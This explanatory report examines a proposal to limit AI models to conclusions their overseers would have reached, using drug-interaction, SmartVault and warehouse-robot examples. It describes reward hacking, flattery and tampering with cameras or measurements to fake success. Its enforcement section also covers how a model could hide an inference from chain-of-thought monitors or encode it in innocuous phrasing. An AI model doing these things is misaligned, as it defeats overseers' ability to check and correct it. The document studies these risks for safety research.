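# Limiting an AI model to conclusions its human overseer would have reached: what it costs and whether it can be enforced

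## What the restriction forbids, and why it has been proposed

AI systems can act on conclusions that the people supervising them have not reached. One proposal for keeping capable systems safe is to let a model act only on conclusions that its overseer already grasps or would have reached. This report calls this rule the restriction. The overseer is the person, team, or trusted system that judges the model's actions and supplies its training signal. The restriction belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. Its stricter and looser versions differ greatly in what they allow.

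Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe codeine to a patient who she knows takes paroxetine, a common antidepressant. She also knows that codeine relieves pain mainly after a liver enzyme, CYP2D6, has turned it into morphine, and that paroxetine blocks that enzyme, but she has never put these facts together. An AI model with access to the same notes does put them together, concludes that codeine will do little for this patient's pain, and recommends a painkiller that does not depend on the enzyme.

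The doctor had every fact she needed but had not drawn the inference. She would instead have lacked a fact if a psychiatrist at another clinic had prescribed the paroxetine and the model, but not the doctor, had read that clinic's record. No amount of thinking would then have led her to the right prescription. Theorists have given this kind of gap a good deal of attention. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that earlier theory about whether an AI would let people switch it off assumed that the people know everything the AI knows, and they drop that assumption. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from a model that has information about tampering with a camera while the people watching the picture see nothing wrong.

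Undrawn inferences are also common, and some are far larger than the doctor's. The World Economic Forum's *A new AI managed to predict a scientific discovery before it happened* (2019) describes a system that identified a promising thermoelectric material (one that turns heat into electricity) from evidence already in the text of past publications. The system connected the compound with words such as "chalcogenide" and "optoelectronic", which are associated with properties that many thermoelectric materials share. A team led by the University of Cambridge asked the language model GPT-4 for drug combinations that might work against a line of breast cancer cells, telling it to avoid standard cancer drugs and favour affordable ones that regulators had already approved. Human scientists then tested its suggestions in the laboratory, starting with 12 combinations.

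A person could in principle have drawn these inferences from the same literature, but nobody reads that many papers. Here the two kinds of gap begin to be hard to tell apart. The codeine inference takes seconds to see once someone points it out. An inference that rests on word patterns across thousands of papers may have no short explanation, which leaves the person who has to approve it not much better off than if they were missing a fact.

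The restriction covers only a model's decision-relevant conclusions, which are beliefs that change which action it takes or recommends. ("Belief" here means information in the model that affects its output, and implies nothing about an inner life.) For example, the belief that codeine will do little for a patient is decision-relevant if the model would otherwise have left the prescription alone. Information about which company makes the tablets normally doesn't affect what the model recommends, but it becomes decision-relevant if the company has recalled a batch. Nobody can therefore list the forbidden beliefs in advance and delete them, so the restriction applies to how the model uses its information.

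The rule requires the overseer to understand only the conclusions that led the model to choose one action over another. It cannot require the overseer to understand everything the action will bring about, because nobody understands all the consequences of any action.

### Four standards

"Already grasps or would have reached" leaves room for at least four readings, listed here from the strictest to the loosest.

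- *Imitation standard*: the overseer would have produced the conclusion unaided.
- *Foresight standard*: the overseer need not have thought of the action, but judges it good before seeing how it turns out.
- *Explanation standard*: the overseer can follow and check the conclusion once the model explains it.
- *Assisted standard*: the overseer can follow and check the conclusion with the help of other AI systems.

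Under the imitation standard, the model must let the codeine prescription stand unless this doctor would have caught the problem herself. She probably would have caught it with ten quiet minutes and a reminder to think about interactions, but probably not at the end of a night shift. If the overseer is the hospital's whole clinical staff, it includes a pharmacist who spots problems like this every week. Anyone who applies the standard has to specify who the overseer is, how long they get to think and which reference books they may use, and generous choices can make the standard much less restrictive.

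The argument for moving to the foresight standard is that people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise one and carry it out. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that rewards each step by the overseer's forecast of its usefulness. They also consider a version in which the overseer approves only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally, but they think it is likely to be too conservative, given this difference in difficulty.

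Suppose the model proposes the other painkiller without comment. The doctor may wonder what is wrong with codeine, remember the enzyme, and approve. Or she may see two reasonable painkillers and no reason to prefer either, in which case the model gets no credit for the better one. She may also approve the substitute because it is cheaper, without ever thinking of the enzyme. The foresight standard applies to the action, so the model can act on a conclusion the overseer has not grasped if she likes the action for another reason.

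The foresight standard rules out approval that waits for the result. The patient's relief the next morning cannot count towards the doctor's rating, and neither could a laboratory test like the Cambridge team's, in which the scientists found out whether a suggested drug combination was good by trying it. The standard does allow forecasts based on general experience. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they trusted its record. But such a forecast is only as reliable as the record behind it. If earlier patients merely seemed to improve, the overseer will still forecast improvement.

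The codeine case is easy under the explanation standard. The model states the three facts, and the doctor checks each one, sees how they fit together, and changes the prescription within a minute. This recovers almost all of the benefit that the imitation standard lost in this example. But the explanation now also helps to earn approval, which creates a new problem. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, examines a scheme that trains an agent to produce an action together with an explanation. The pair's score is the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. These two parts conflict when a good explanation would make the overseer think less of the action. If the substitute painkiller can harm the kidneys, for example, a full explanation includes that risk, and the evaluation drops. Farquhar and colleagues likewise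 allow the agent to argue for its action before the overseer rates it, but warn that this can make a single bad action more likely to win approval.

The assisted standard adds nothing when the case involves three facts about two drugs. It matters when the patient takes eleven drugs, the relevant evidence is spread over several hundred papers, and even an honest explanation from the model runs to forty pages. A second system can then look up the papers, test the steps one at a time and show the doctor where the argument is weakest. It is fair to ask whether she has then followed the conclusion or only a summary of it. Farquhar and colleagues list a similar way of producing approval, in which the overseer delegates the forecast to a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. The model's plans then have to make sense to that predictor. The overseer must consider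 whether the predictor shares her aims, and she may approve something harmful because the predictor correctly foresaw that it would score well.

### Reward and the unreadable plan

The restriction responds to a problem with how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the overseer or an automatic stand-in scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Repeating this many times can produce skills that nobody demonstrated, but it also reinforces any other behaviour that happens to score well.

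Reward hacking is earning a high training score through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. For example, people rate answers that agree with them more highly, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them. A medical model trained on patients' ratings might learn to give reassuring advice instead of correct advice. This requires no malice, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and the score doesn't match the designers' intention in every case.

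When developers notice the bad behaviour, they usually change the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works only when the overseer can detect the behaviour, which is harder in longer tasks. Over many steps, an agent can interfere with the tools people use to check it, or reach situations the overseer has little experience with.

It would help if the overseer could read the model's reasons. Many current models write out text while working towards an answer, which researchers call the chain of thought, but this text may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In the codeine case, the model might write out the three facts and the link between them. It could also write that the substitute is a standard choice for this kind of pain, when the enzyme was what decided the recommendation. A doctor who read only the text would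 approve the second version without learning that there was an inference to check.

As a result, the overseer faces some plans that score well but make no sense to her. The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players. After the game they understood that it was brilliant, and nobody had to take this on trust because the rules of Go determine who wins. Most real tasks have no such clear test of success. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when the reward itself may be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy with a high score may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that has led to a situation where the score no longer measures what it should. They see no general reason to expect that people can tell which.

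Suppose a hospital trains a prescribing model on its readmission records, giving it a higher reward when fewer patients return. The model starts to recommend a drug combination that none of the hospital's pharmacologists can make sense of, and readmissions fall. The combination may be a better treatment, or it may make patients so ill that they go to a larger hospital across town, whose records are not counted. The model's score would be the same in either case. Forbidding the model to act on anything the pharmacologists could not follow would block the combination whether it was helpful or harmful. The whole case for the restriction is that it prevents such harm, and most of the case against it is that it also rules out better treatments.

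Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the system could do. Farquhar and colleagues meant their method for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, and wanted researchers to study it before such systems arrived. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that the harm those systems could do was limited.

### Restricting the model or improving the overseer

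Developers can restrict a model to plans its overseer can understand, or they can help the overseer understand more plans. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts can understand to a spotlit area within the space of all possible strategies. AlphaGo showed that training by reward does not keep a system inside that area. The restriction keeps the model inside it, while the alternative, called scalable or amplified oversight, widens the beam until it covers whatever the model does, typically by giving the overseer AI assistance.

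Google DeepMind's general safety plan leans towards widening what overseers can judge. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at human level, and expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer grows. They therefore plan to use AI to help humans oversee sufficiently powerful systems. They describe AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. Restricting such a system to conclusions biologists would have reached unaided would remove most of the reason for having it.

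Widening what the overseer can follow may not go far enough. Farquhar and colleagues say that every method proposed so far works only up to a point, and that there may be reasons why this is unavoidable. They still want to combine widening with their own approach, and several of them, including Rohin Shah, also co-wrote the general plan. The assisted standard combines the two responses by holding the model to what the overseer can follow and using other systems to extend what the overseer can follow.

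Whether the restriction is worth adopting depends on how much capability the model would lose and whether training can make it obey the rule rather than appear to. Both answers depend on which standard is in force, and the choice pushes them in opposite directions. Under the imitation standard, an auditor could give the same cases to doctors who have not seen the model's recommendations and look for differences. The model would then be about as good as those doctors, though quicker and never tired. But it could raise its score by using excluded conclusions unnoticed, so a strict standard rewards evasion. Under the assisted standard, the model gives up much less and has less to gain by cheating. But the doctor must judge an argument she could not have built, with help from a system she cannot fully check. If she wrongly believes she has understood the argument, the model acts with her recorded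 approval on a conclusion she does not grasp.

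## Theoretical arguments about the cost

Suppose an overseer has to choose between two plans. She understands plan A, which is worth 10. A model proposes plan B, which she does not understand. With probability p it is worth 16, and otherwise it does harm and is worth −40. Under the restriction she must choose plan A, which leaves her 6 worse off if B is good and 50 better off if B is bad. The expected value of B is 16p − 40(1 − p), or 56p − 40. This exceeds 10 only when p is above 50/56, or about 0.89, so she does better under the restriction when p is lower.

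How much she gives up by refusing B depends heavily on how good plan A is. If she understands no plan for the task, her alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, and B becomes worth trying once p exceeds 40/56, about 0.71. A hospital with a decent treatment for a disease therefore gives up less by refusing a treatment it doesn't understand than a hospital with no treatment does.

She could also find out whether B is good before choosing. If finding out reduces the value she gets by k, then taking B when it is good and A when it is bad has an expected value of 10 + 6p − k. At p = 0.5, this is worth doing if k is less than 3. The explanation and assisted standards are both ways of getting this information, and much of the theoretical debate is about the size of k.

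In practice nobody knows p. The overseer could estimate it from the record of similar plans, but that estimate can be wrong because a search for high scores does not pick plans at random. Suppose there are 1,000 plans she cannot follow, of which 950 are genuine and 50 only look good because they interfere with the measurements. Suppose also that the highest apparent value is 16, and that 20 genuine plans and 40 fakes reach it. Fakes reach it more often because a plan that controls the measurements can produce any reading. A search for the best-looking plan will return one of these 60, so the chance that it is genuine is one in three, although 95% of all the plans are genuine. Plan B would be worth 13.2 at p = 0.95, more than plan A, but it is worth about −21 at p = 1/3.

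### The SmartVault and the price of understanding

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues for the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory group, centers on a case of this kind. An AI system called the SmartVault runs a building that holds a diamond. The building has a camera and machinery for stopping burglars, which is too complicated for the owner to operate. The system's predictor uses the footage so far to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. A second model, trained on people's ratings, estimates how good that footage would look to them. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the highest estimate.

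The owner can follow some of the sequences of actions. Others are too complicated to follow, so he can judge them only by the camera footage. One of these might trap a thief, but another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce footage that looks just as good. More cameras would help only until the search found a sequence that looked good on all of them.

The explanation standard would protect the diamond from the system's tricks, but not from a burglar who could be stopped only by a sequence of actions too intricate for the owner to follow.

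Christiano and colleagues would prefer to let the system use intricate plans and get it to report a few plain facts about them. To predict footage of a diamond that is no longer there, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The owner could reject the plan without knowing how the trick works, as long as the system truthfully answers "no" to the question "Is the diamond still in the room?" If this worked, it would limit the system much less than the restriction would. Truthful answers are hard to get because training might instead produce what they call a human simulator, which gives the answer a person watching the footage would believe.

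The most ambitious version of the assisted standard is to have AI assistants do most of the work of teaching the owner what the system knows. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable, but still see a problem with how much computation this could take. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. People learn through what the report calls "doing science", which includes reading, argument and observation as well as experiments. People who learn this way understand the changes they make to their picture of the world. Gradient descent doesn't require this understanding, so it may need far less computation to acquire some kinds of knowledge.

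One example is a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. Training a network to predict how proteins fold could cost much less than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If the explaining network cost ten times as much, a developer who could afford only the predictor would have to choose between using it without understanding it and using a much weaker model that people can understand.

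This argument shows only that the cost could be large. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They acknowledge that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They even suggest that science might take fewer resources than gradient descent for learning about a deep change in physics, where people can trace how the new structures give rise to the old ones. Teaching people probably takes little effort for something like the codeine inference and much more for something like the word patterns that pointed to a new thermoelectric material.

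### Competition and facts that nobody can check

A careful developer could accept the loss in performance and use only plans that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about other developers. If incomprehensible plans work much better, developers will have strong incentives to build systems that use them, and someone may deploy one despite the risk. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for safety methods that are competitive, meaning they need only a little more computation than the unsafe system they replace.

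The two-plan example shows how this could happen even if everyone calculates carefully. Suppose a company gets the whole benefit of plan B when it goes well but bears only a quarter of the harm when it goes badly, while other people bear the rest. To the company, B is worth 16p − 10(1 − p), which beats plan A when p is above 20/26, about 0.77. At p = 0.8, B is worth 10.8 to the company but only 4.8 when everyone's losses are counted. A company that follows the restriction makes the better choice for society but earns less than a rival that ignores it.

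Paul Christiano, the report's first author, describes the same dilemma in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see how it turns out, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which permanently rules out a large range of things the AI could do. He thinks competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem, because people who didn't have to race anyone to keep what they had could take as long as they liked to understand each proposal. He adds that people would want to get richer quickly even without rivals, and guesses that the problem would then be perhaps a third as large.

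The competitiveness premise therefore assumes that incomprehensible plans work better and that people cannot agree to avoid using them. Both claims need evidence. Christiano regards such an agreement as one of two solutions; the other is technical progress that removes the trade-off. If every developer had to follow the restriction, each would still lose the value of the good plans it excludes, but none would lose its market position by complying.

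Christiano has also argued that the loss would affect ordinary decisions as well as exotic physics. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that predicts checkable facts would also report it. Everything else is inaccessible, even if a model relies on it constantly. For example, a model may need a detailed picture of Alice's thoughts to predict what she will say tomorrow, but people can check only what she says. Similarly, people can read a bank statement but may be unable to find out who really controls the account.

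In his view, inaccessible information becomes dangerous if people care about it, if using it gives an advantage, and if some AI systems can use it to pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. To illustrate the advantage, he describes a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would use up whatever it did not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose patience, and soon nobody would want to work there. Running a superhuman business might similarly depend on facts that its human owners can't check, and owners who accepted only checkable plans would lose to AI systems without that restriction. People are also at a disadvantage because using AI to promote human welfare requires access to one particular, very complicated quantity, whereas a dangerous system needs only some goal that it can track.

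The company in this example is more like an automatic score than a human overseer. A good manager knows not to insult her customers even though she can't measure goodwill, and the foresight standard lets her use the same kind of judgement to rate a model's proposals. She loses out only when she can neither measure a fact nor judge it. Nobody knows how often a business would depend on such facts. Christiano described the argument as informal and was unsure how bad the problem would be or how early it would appear.

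### Enlarging what people grasp

If the restriction limits a model most where people know least, giving people better beliefs would make it less limiting. Imitative generalisation is a proposal for doing this with the efficiency of gradient descent. It relies on a generous reading of what the overseer "would have reached", in which the model may use whatever people would have concluded if they had learned from all the data the model has seen.

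Suppose some workers have to sort photographs of dogs by breed, but they don't know the breeds. They have one set of photographs with correct labels, D, and need to label a second set, D′. Every husky in D happens to be standing on snow, while some of the huskies in D′ are on grass. A network trained on D could learn that any photograph with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. This rule works on D and fails on grass. A person would find it absurd and would expect the word "husky" to refer to the large, fluffy, wolf-like animal in the picture. Imitative generalisation makes use of this human sense of what is plausible:

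1. Let z be a set of beliefs about the task, such as a written guide to the breeds. People compare different guides and say which is more plausible, and a model learns to predict their judgements. This gives the human prior, P(z).
2. People look at a photograph x and judge how likely a label y is if the guide is correct. A second model learns to predict these judgements, which gives the likelihood, P(y | x, z).
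3. A computer searches for the guide z* that maximises log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum covers every labelled photograph in D. As the search moves on to new guides, people judge some of those as well, so that the two models stay accurate.
4. People read z* and use it to label a sample of photographs from D′.
5. A final model learns to imitate these labels and applies them to the rest of D′.

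The final model learns from the same kind of photographs it has to label. People generalize from snow to grass using the guide.

The objective weighs plausibility against evidence. If the snow rule and the wolf rule fit D equally well, the one with the higher prior scores higher. Suppose people find the wolf rule 10,000 times more plausible, a lead of about 9.2 in log probability, but the snow rule gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, against 0.90 for the wolf rule. Each photograph then reduces the lead by about 0.095, so the snow rule scores higher after 97 photographs. With enough data, people will adopt a belief they first thought absurd, and the model may then act on it under the restriction. The method could recover some of the lost capability this way. In this case it would also give people a false belief, because D contains no husky on grass to correct it.

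Asking a model to predict the breed and explain its prediction would be simpler, but the explanation might be unrelated to how the model reached its answer. In imitative generalisation, the guide's score depends on how well people can predict the labels using it, so a guide that merely sounds convincing scores well on the prior but badly on the likelihood.

It is hard to find a suitable form for z. A written guide may not be enough, because people recognise dogs without being able to say exactly how. A blind worker with only a text would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel. Instead, z could be a neural network with notes, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears". The worker could then run the network and read the notes. But if someone labelled the snow detector as a husky detector, the network would do just as well on D. People would have to notice a flaw in its structure,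 for example that the supposed husky detector responds without any signal from the ears, tail or coat. It is unclear whether they could do this for a network that contains everything a capable model knows.

Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalisation speculative, and they have a further objection, ontology mismatch, that would remain even if these difficulties were resolved. An ontology here is the set of things and categories that someone uses to describe the world. The vault's owner thinks in terms of diamonds and robbers. Ideally z* would add to this picture, perhaps by explaining how transistors behave, without changing the familiar parts. A different ontology is sometimes easy to translate. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, a simple procedure can find the diamond by searching those points.

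But the z that scores best might not refer to diamonds or robbers. It might predict events from large-scale social patterns, without referring to individual people, or from correlations that nobody has words for. The owner could then use z* to predict the footage perfectly and still not know whether the diamond was in the room. He would have all of the model's beliefs but no basis for approving the plan, even under the assisted standard.

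Christiano and colleagues see some hope here. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the simulation's program. Working out its rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program running in front of us, we might match its parts to familiar things in just a few years. The right match might even be obvious once someone found it. But they cannot say how people would know that a match was correct. They are also unsure how much this problem matters, and estimate that it makes up anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of getting models to report what they know.

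Ontology mismatch is less of a threat if developers use gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as the behaviour of transistors, and keep human concepts for everything else. Christiano and colleagues mention this hope but set it aside because they are interested in the worst case. The hope still matters for estimating the restriction's likely cost, since many useful systems are narrow.

### How far imitation can go

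Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that a model that only learns to predict people's answers can outperform those people. He identifies five ways this could happen.

Two of the ways a model can outperform the people it learns from require no new ideas. First, people give different answers to the same question, and a model that gives the average answer avoids many of their errors. Second, people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the typical answer will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. It can therefore outperform any single person across a wide range of questions, although for each question there may be an expert who would have done equally well. The imitation standard allows both if the overseer is a whole profession rather than a single doctor.

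The third way, interpolation, can produce an answer that nobody had. Cunningham shows this with simple algebra, which a machine with three switches can illustrate. Each switch adds a fixed amount to a reading when up and subtracts the same amount when down. Nobody knows that the amounts are 5, 2 and 1. Ann has seen the machine read 8 with all three switches up and 4 with only the second switch down, so she can work out that the second switch is worth 2 and the other two add up to 6. Ben has also seen the reading of 8, and has seen the machine read 6 with only the third switch down, so he knows that the third switch is worth 1 and the other two add up to 7.

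Now someone asks what the machine will read with the first switch up and the other two down. The correct answer is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. Ann cannot tell how the 6 divides between the first and third switches. If she splits it equally, she predicts −2. If Ben does the same with his 7, he predicts −1. A computer that has learned from both sets of readings can work out all three amounts and correctly predicts 2.

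Whether the restriction allows this answer depends on who the overseer is. Neither Ann nor Ben would have reached it alone, but they would have reached it within a minute of comparing notes. If the overseer is defined as Ann and Ben in conversation, the restriction allows the answer. It is much harder to say what thousands of people who have never met would have concluded together.

Cunningham's fourth mechanism is that a model may have better priors, meaning assumptions about which patterns to expect. Suppose a model learns from centuries of astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks it where Venus will be on 16 June, it should answer as an astronomer would, based on what people already believe. If someone asks it to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may use the cycle and give a better answer, based on a conclusion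 nobody has reached. This case is hypothetical, and Cunningham knew of no clear example in a real language model.

The last mechanism is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text or an attractive picture that they could not have produced, and a model that has learned to predict their judgements can search for something they would rate highly. Cunningham cites a system that learned from people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although he notes that the human writers may have been aiming for something other than what the raters wanted. Because this system learned from ratings, it is better evidence about the foresight standard.

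Imitation can also make a model worse than the people it learns from. Cunningham conjectures that if Ann and Ben wrote down their guesses for every setting of the switches, including those they have never seen, the computer would learn the average of their beliefs. With only the second switch down, it would predict 2.5, although Ann has seen the machine read 4. His account leaves out systems that learn from a source other than people, such as AlphaGo, which had improved by playing against itself before it made its 37th move.

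Cunningham described the evidence for superhuman imitation as unclear. He had not found a clear question that a language model could answer reliably and no person could, and he noted that many tests treat human answers as correct, which would hide any advantage the model had. His argument still weakens the claim that training a model purely by imitation must limit it to human level, but it also raises a safety concern, because a model trained this way could act on conclusions that no overseer would have reached. A developer who wants to enforce the imitation standard would have to check for such conclusions separately.

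### When the overseer cannot credit a warning

In the two-plan example, the plan the overseer understands is safe. But sometimes the plan she understands is dangerous and she doesn't realize it, and then the restriction can cause harm.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) analyses a case like this. A warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. The operator on the warehouse floor can't see this, but only she knows how much she cares about speed and accidents. If the bracket is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to her on average. If it is broken, there is a 70% chance that the stack topples, a loss of 1,000, and a 20% chance that the robot drops the item, a loss of 700, so the expected value is −840.

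Before the retrieval, the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The retrieval therefore has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she is willing to allow it. In the game, the robot can either proceed or ask for oversight, which carries a penalty of 100, but it cannot stop by itself. If the operator does not treat a request as evidence of danger, she will let the retrieval go ahead even when the robot asks. The robot can predict this, so it proceeds without asking to avoid the penalty, and the stack probably comes down.

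If the robot and the operator both know that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, however, the operator can infer from a request that the bracket is broken, and she stops the retrieval. The robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to this operator objecting to the hazardous retrieval at all. Even so, the expected gain from this arrangement is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposal.

Without it, the operator intervenes only if she already thinks the chance of a hazard is above 430/1,270, or about 0.34. Below that level, the robot's knowledge doesn't help her, however certain the robot is. Tong calls this range of cases a "slab" of avoidable harm. Oddly, the operator is less likely to heed warnings from a robot whose proposals are usually safe.

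Under the imitation standard, the robot would have to go ahead, because the operator would never have discovered the broken bracket from the floor. Under the explanation standard, it could tell her about the bracket, and she could send someone up a ladder to look. The request in Tong's game only alerts her to a hazard without giving her any way to check, so she avoids the accident by trusting the robot. Developers could also make an exception that lets a model decline to act for reasons its overseer does not understand. This would prevent the warehouse accident, but refusing to act can also do harm, for example if a medical model withholds a treatment the patient needs.

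If the situation repeats, the operator can learn from accidents. In Tong's example, 90% of hazardous retrievals topple a stack or drop an item, and this never happens when the bracket is sound, so a single accident is enough to convince her. The robot can also ask even though it expects her to ignore the request. If she understands afterwards what the request meant, she will step in the next time. This is better than never asking if the robot thinks it likely enough that she would object to the hazard. When the next round counts 90% as much as the present one, the required probability is only about 0.13.

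These results depend on the robot and the operator receiving the same reward. The robot then has nothing to gain from a false alarm, so the operator can safely believe it once she knows what a request means. But developers want the restriction for systems whose goals may differ from their own. A robot that had learned to avoid awkward shelves could send the same warning when the bracket was sound, and the operator on the floor could not tell that the warning was false.

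## Theoretical arguments about enforcement

A hospital that adopts the restriction still has to train a model to follow it. Suppose the hospital uses the imitation standard, and the doctor in the codeine case would have missed the interaction with paroxetine. The model must then leave her prescription alone. The trainer could try to restrict the model's recommendations, its written reasoning, or the computations inside its network.

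### What the model does, writes and computes

A model's recommendations are the easiest part of its output to train on because the trainer can see them. If the model is penalized whenever its recommendation differs from the doctor's choice, it will eventually recommend codeine. But its chain of thought may still contain the whole inference, followed by a remark that this doctor would prescribe codeine anyway.

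The trainer could also penalise the inference wherever it appears in the chain of thought. This would remove it from the text, but the model might still make the inference without writing it down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example of this. The researchers told Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 mentally while copying a sentence about an old painting. They then used a tool that lists words the model's internal state makes it more likely to say, immediately or later. Partway through the word "crookedly", the tool listed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

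A model's written reasoning can stop matching its behaviour because the text serves two purposes. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes how training shapes the text to help produce a high-scoring output, and a monitor then uses the same text to predict what the model will do. Training a model to write less can remove details that the monitor needs, and training it against a monitor can teach it to leave out whatever the monitor looks for. A model could also keep its outputs the same while changing what a piece of text leads to, which would turn the text into a private code. For example, the phrase "a standard choice for this kind of pain" might come to mean that the patient's enzyme is blocked. Anwar and colleagues also found that suitable training can strengthen the link between text and behaviour.

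A trainer who penalised the network's internal signals would face a similar problem, because any tool reads only some of them. The tool in the arithmetic test picks out a part of the network's state that accounts for at most 10% of the variation in internal activity, and its basic version can find only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In another test, the model correctly continued a passage with an adjective, but the tool listed nothing like "adjective" while the model read the passage. The tool did list the word when the researchers asked which part of speech would come next. The network used the information both times, but only the direct question put it in a form the tool could read.

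If a network never represents the drug interaction, the model cannot write about it or act on it, although it might still recommend the other painkiller because it is cheaper. But the restriction only forbids acting on the conclusion that the drugs interact, so the trainer needs to know what the model would have recommended without that conclusion. The trainer cannot determine this from the recommendation, the text, or a list of concepts active in the network.

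### The labelling problem

To penalise the model for using the interaction, someone has to notice that it drew the inference and know what the doctor would have concluded without the model, both of which are hard.

Researchers call an inference like this one "two-hop" because it goes from paroxetine to the enzyme and from the enzyme to codeine. The enzyme is the bridge, and a trainer might look for it inside the network. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether language models go through the separate steps or store the combined relation. A model that has read in a textbook that codeine works poorly with paroxetine can recall this without representing the enzyme at all. Finding the bridge wouldn't show that the model used it, either. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports earlier analyses in which networks retrieved the bridge correctly but often didn't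 use it in later layers.

The trainer also cannot assume that a model has drawn an inference just because it has the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts, so they could not have memorised the answers. When they did not write out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

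It is just as hard to establish what the doctor would have concluded. Once the trainer shows her the inference, she may find it obvious and sincerely say that she would have seen it. One common model treats a person's information as a set of possibilities. Jago (2006) explains in *Imagine the Possibilities* that, on this model, nothing that follows from the information can be new to her, although in practice it often is. The model therefore implies that the doctor already had the conclusion, and the restriction would allow every inference from facts she knows, however long the chain.

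*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses a more realistic view, developed by the philosophers Elga and Rayo, that people can access different information under different conditions. The doctor might remember the enzyme at once when answering an exam question about it, but not while treating a patient with back pain. The trainer therefore has to specify what prompts her, as well as how long she gets to think.

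One fix is to ask the overseer to write down her prescription before she sees the model's, so that hindsight can't affect her answer. The question has to be open, because asking whether she has considered the liver enzyme would give her the inference. But her answer to an open question shows what she prescribes, not why. If she chooses the other painkiller because it is cheaper, the trainer can't tell whether she noticed the interaction. She also has to work through every training case herself.

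Labels collected this way can also unintentionally teach the model to predict the doctor's mistakes. Suppose she catches 60% of such interactions when she is rested and 20% at the end of a night shift. The model gets 1 point for recommending the better painkiller, minus 2 if her earlier answer shows that she missed the interaction, and 0 for recommending codeine. If she catches the interaction with probability q, the better painkiller earns 1 − 2(1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only when q is above 0.5. The highest-scoring model therefore recommends the better painkiller when she is rested and codeine when she is tired, which is when she most needs help.

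The trainer could instead wait until a recommendation looks suspicious and then show the patient's chart to a second doctor who has not seen the model's answer. This takes less work, but the second doctor may know more or less than the first. The second doctor could also guess from being sent the case that something is wrong with it, so the trainer would have to mix it in with ordinary cases.

Christiano and colleagues consider a similar division of labour for the SmartVault, in which one person operates the building and tries to fool another, who only watches. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds none, and concludes that all is well. The operator can label the case correctly, and the observer's answer shows what an uninformed person would have missed. But a model could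 get every such case right by checking for all hundred flaws, and still be wrong about an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* distinguishes strategies that people could not have come up with from strategies that they cannot recognise as a problem. Pairs of people can provide examples only of strategies that someone could come up with.

A third repair is to train a separate model to predict the doctor's conclusions. This predictor can label millions of cases, and hindsight doesn't affect it if its training data come from doctors who had not seen the answer. But it is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, where the model in training is most likely to have reached a conclusion the doctor would not have. If the predictor has learned from many doctors, it may also combine what they know and predict a conclusion that none of them would have reached,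 as Cunningham's argument about imitation suggests. And if it wrongly predicts that the doctor would have made certain inferences, training will reward the other model for using them.

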